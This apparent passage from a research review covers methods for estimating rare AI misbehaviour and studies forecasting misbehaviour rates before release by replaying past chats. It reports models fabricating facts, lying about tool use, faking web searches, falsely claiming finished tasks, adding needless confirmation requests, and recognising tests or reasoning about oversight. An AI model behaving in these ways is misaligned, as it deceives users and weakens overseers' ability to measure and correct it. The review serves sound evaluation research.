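The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The factor q^(a−2) makes the same relative error cost about the same for a rare event as for a common one. The exponent a sets the relative cost of underestimation. These are the costs when ε is negligible:

| Estimate | Cost with a = 1.5 | Cost with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
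| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

Suppose one method always gives an estimate 100 times too high, while a second is exactly right nine times out of ten and 1,000 times too low otherwise. With a = 1.5, their average losses are 16 and 6, so the second method does better. Raising a to 2 changes the losses to 3.6 and 99, so the first does better.

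The real methods showed the same reversal. The next table gives their average losses over eight types of input.

| Model | QLD, a = 1.5 | Splitting, a = 1.5 | QLD, a = 2 | Splitting, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| Two layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

Splitting's estimates were generally closer to the truth, but a few were far too low, and those few dominate its average when a = 2. A developer deciding whether to release a model that could cause a catastrophe might therefore prefer QLD, whose exaggerated estimates would mostly lead to unnecessary checks. With limited staff and hundreds of possible failures to investigate, a developer might prefer splitting, because QLD would raise too many false alarms. But splitting is much slower, taking about 400 seconds per token on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 for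 QLD.

Importance sampling over inputs did worse on average than the other two methods in both settings, although Pernice and Aranguri note that it was the best method in Wu and Hilton's comparison. Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved its results, and dropped the adjustment that could turn an estimate of zero into a positive number. Either change could have affected the ranking.

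The averages make the advantage of splitting at a = 1.5 look more certain than it is. A token with a probability of one in a billion appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate used as its true value has a standard error of almost 50%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model. It kept its lead when they gave extra weight to the rarest of the remaining tokens.

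These comparisons between QLD, splitting and input search all use single-token outputs from models with one, two or four layers. The inputs are independent random tokens, not questions that a person might ask. A harmful answer is usually hundreds of tokens long, and many different answers can cause the same harm, so a tester would need to replace the score s with a measure of how close an input comes to producing any of them. Nobody has yet shown that the methods work for such behaviours or for models as large as those companies deploy.

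## Do misbehaviour rates forecast before release match those seen afterwards?

A forecast of a deployment's riskiest query is hard to check, because finding that query would mean grading every conversation. A forecast of the average rate of a fairly common misbehaviour is easier to check, because the developer can grade a sample of real conversations after release. OpenAI made and checked such forecasts for several models in its GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, but so was the assumption that rates would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The forecasts did better than that assumption mainly for behaviours whose rates changed a lot.

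### Replaying old conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. A third model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way to get the realised rate.

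The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, around 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so even the rates seen after release describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the other nine were kinds of dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as inventing the results of a web search.

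The same grader produces both rates, so agreement between them doesn't show that the grader is accurate. If it wrongly flags 30 harmless replies in every 100,000, a true rise from 5 to 15 misbehaviours will look like a rise from 35 to 45. A forecast of no change would seem to be off by a factor of about 1.3, when it is really off by a factor of 3.

### Three hypotheses and three sets of numbers

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance. The first was that their forecasts would be more accurate than repeating the previous model's rates. The second was that they would be more accurate than estimates from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misalignment would appear in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more.

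The research team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before any member looked at the outcomes. The team then found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. The table gives the number of categories in which the simulation did better and the p-value for the average difference.

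| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The only forecasts made before release therefore supported neither of the first two hypotheses. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered without mentioning the revision. The paper explains the revision and adds that the final p = 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

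Challenging Prompts is also a fairly weak baseline for exact rates. To turn a test score into a forecast, the researchers fitted a line with two constants to just three earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the forecast from the line was 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and the forecast from the simulation was 12.0.

The score behind the p-values has the same form as a language model's loss. If p is the forecast rate and θ the realised one, it is

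score = −[θ ln p + (1 − θ) ln(1 − p)]

and lower is better. A threefold error costs a hundred times as much for a behaviour seen 300 times per 100,000 as for one seen three times, so a few common behaviours can decide the result. Measured in millionths, the simulation scored 996 worse than the old rates on fabricated facts, 570 worse on calculator hacking and 974 better on lying about tools. The other 17 categories together came to only about 54 worse. One of the two mistakes was in the old rate for fabricated facts, which someone had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting that single number moved the first p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

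A p-value of 0.66 doesn't show that the simulation is worse than repeating the old rates. With 20 categories and such uneven weights, the test could easily miss a modest advantage.

### Why a correlation of 0.91 is weak evidence

Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Here are nine of the GPT-5.4 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses the browser tool to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched the web.

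| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, realised | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
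| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Fabricated facts were common under both models and extremism was rare under both. Anyone who knows this will get a high correlation without forecasting any change at all. Let b be the standard deviation of the old log rates across categories, and c the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes are unrelated to the old rates, repeating the old rates gives a correlation of

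b / √(b² + c²)

For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, b is about 0.65 and c about 0.33 in base-ten logarithms, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.89. The actual correlation between GPT-5.2's rates and GPT-5.4's was 0.87. For the simulation, it was 0.88.

Comparing the forecast changes in rates with the realised changes is a harder test. The correlation between the two was only about 0.39, though it rises to about 0.73 when calculator hacking is excluded. Both correlations are slightly inflated because the forecast and realised changes are calculated from the same measured GPT-5.2 rate, so any error in that rate shifts them in the same direction.

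Correlation also doesn't measure constant bias. If every forecast were a third of the true rate, the correlation on a logarithmic scale would still be perfect. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were on average about a third too low, and underestimating misbehaviour is more dangerous than overestimating it.

### Large changes

The best evidence for the method comes from the 13 cases in which the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and a prediction from Challenging Prompts was also available. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases, and Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, because no model had given an unsafe answer to any of its extremism prompts. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the other nine are retrospective.

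For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate was closer than the old rate to the rate seen after release in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when the real change is small.

A developer can't use this division before release, though, because they know only which changes the simulation predicts, not which rates will actually change a lot. The forecasts implied a change by a factor of at least 1.5 from GPT-5.2's realised rates in eight categories, and they got the direction right in five. They got it wrong for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

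The researchers test direction by comparing a simulation of the old model with a simulation of the new one. This removes some of the bias. For harassment, the simulated rate barely moved, from 37.6 to 36.5, while the realised rate rose slightly, from 56.0 to 63.4. A forecaster could apply the simulated change to the old realised rate, which would improve the forecast from 36.5 to 54. But the same adjustment makes the forecast for sexual content worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the realised rate was 110.

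Chance also affects the rarest categories. At the forecast rate of 1.3 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 conversations would contain two or three replies flagged for extremism.

### Imperfect simulation or changed traffic?

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let s_old be its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, s_new its simulated rate on its own, and r the realised rate. Then

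s_old / r = (s_old / s_new) · (s_new / r)

The first factor on the right measures the effect of changed traffic, and the second measures the effect of imperfect simulation. These effects can partly cancel. If using old conversations doubles the forecast rate and the simulation cuts it to a third, the forecast is off by a factor of only 1.5.

Imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors. It was the main reason for the worst one, for calculator hacking. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main fault was a sampling system that differed from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this.

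This is a fairly mild test of distribution shift, because both sets of conversations come from the same product and were held only a few months apart. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December 2025 and January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 ones from March. Williams and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what models can do. New tools or a much more capable model could lead users to make requests that don't appear in any earlier conversation.

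In the median category, the realised rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI sometimes changes a model's standing instructions during a deployment, so some of the weekly variation may not come from users. The researchers now think that using only the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated sessions and took the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitator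 had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the imitator and the judge against each other, so a different judge might find differences.

Replaying GPT-5.4's own coding sessions gave misalignment rates close to the real ones. The researchers also forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but their paper doesn't report the actual rates.

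### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the test conversations, the measured rate will be

a · (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) · (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model misbehaves 10 times per 100,000 when it recognises a test and 100 times per 100,000 when it doesn't. A test it recognises 99% of the time (a = 0.99) then gives a rate of about 11 per 100,000, while one it recognises 5% of the time gives about 96.

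Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2. They asked a fresh copy of the model whether each conversation came from an evaluation. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about how others oversee or score the model.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as an evaluation | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
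|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (software problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

In every group of traditional evaluations, including three not shown here, the model classified at least 98.9% of conversations as tests. Most seemed to be recognisable from obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it classified as tests came from users trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

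This is strong evidence that replayed conversations look more natural than traditional tests. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so while answering normally. The comparison also used GPT-5.2 to replay its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation whose earlier replies came from an older model, and it might detect the difference.

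### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

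Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Forecast and realised rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the realised rates. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at close to its real rate, although no model did this when people wrote those conversations. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0.

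The forecasts were much worse for six categories related to tool use, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. That ratio must use a different measure of error, since the average of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories is too low to allow it. Larger errors for tool use are still plausible, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

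They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a judge found any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misalignment in artificial conversations, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults, such as made-up facts, may account for much of both scores. If so, a general factor is again dominating an average, and the correlation is little evidence that ordinary chats can predict rare and serious failures.

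### What the forecasts can't rule out

The third hypothesis held up, since an audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The threshold of about 3 per 100,000 comes from the sample size. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten new behaviours that common, the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. Their evidence is one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which they already knew about when the audit found it in a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment.

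OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it, while a billion real conversations would contain about 100 such failures. The researchers suggest a form of importance sampling, but this can't help if the old conversations contain nothing that would trigger the failure.

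Counting rare failures is difficult even after they have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the company's four break-ins but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe. A rate of four in 481 million cannot be applied to a deployment, because the transcripts came largely from tests and training, and the four incidents shared a cause.

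Anthropic also has to judge risks for which it has no realised rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. Replayed conversations could provide evidence about the first kind, but they would reveal the second only if they included the situations in which it appears. The report lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that relevant abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

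In October, METR published an outside assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and used only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

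Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited ability becomes a weaker reason with each more capable model, even if the rates of misbehaviour in ordinary conversations stay the same.
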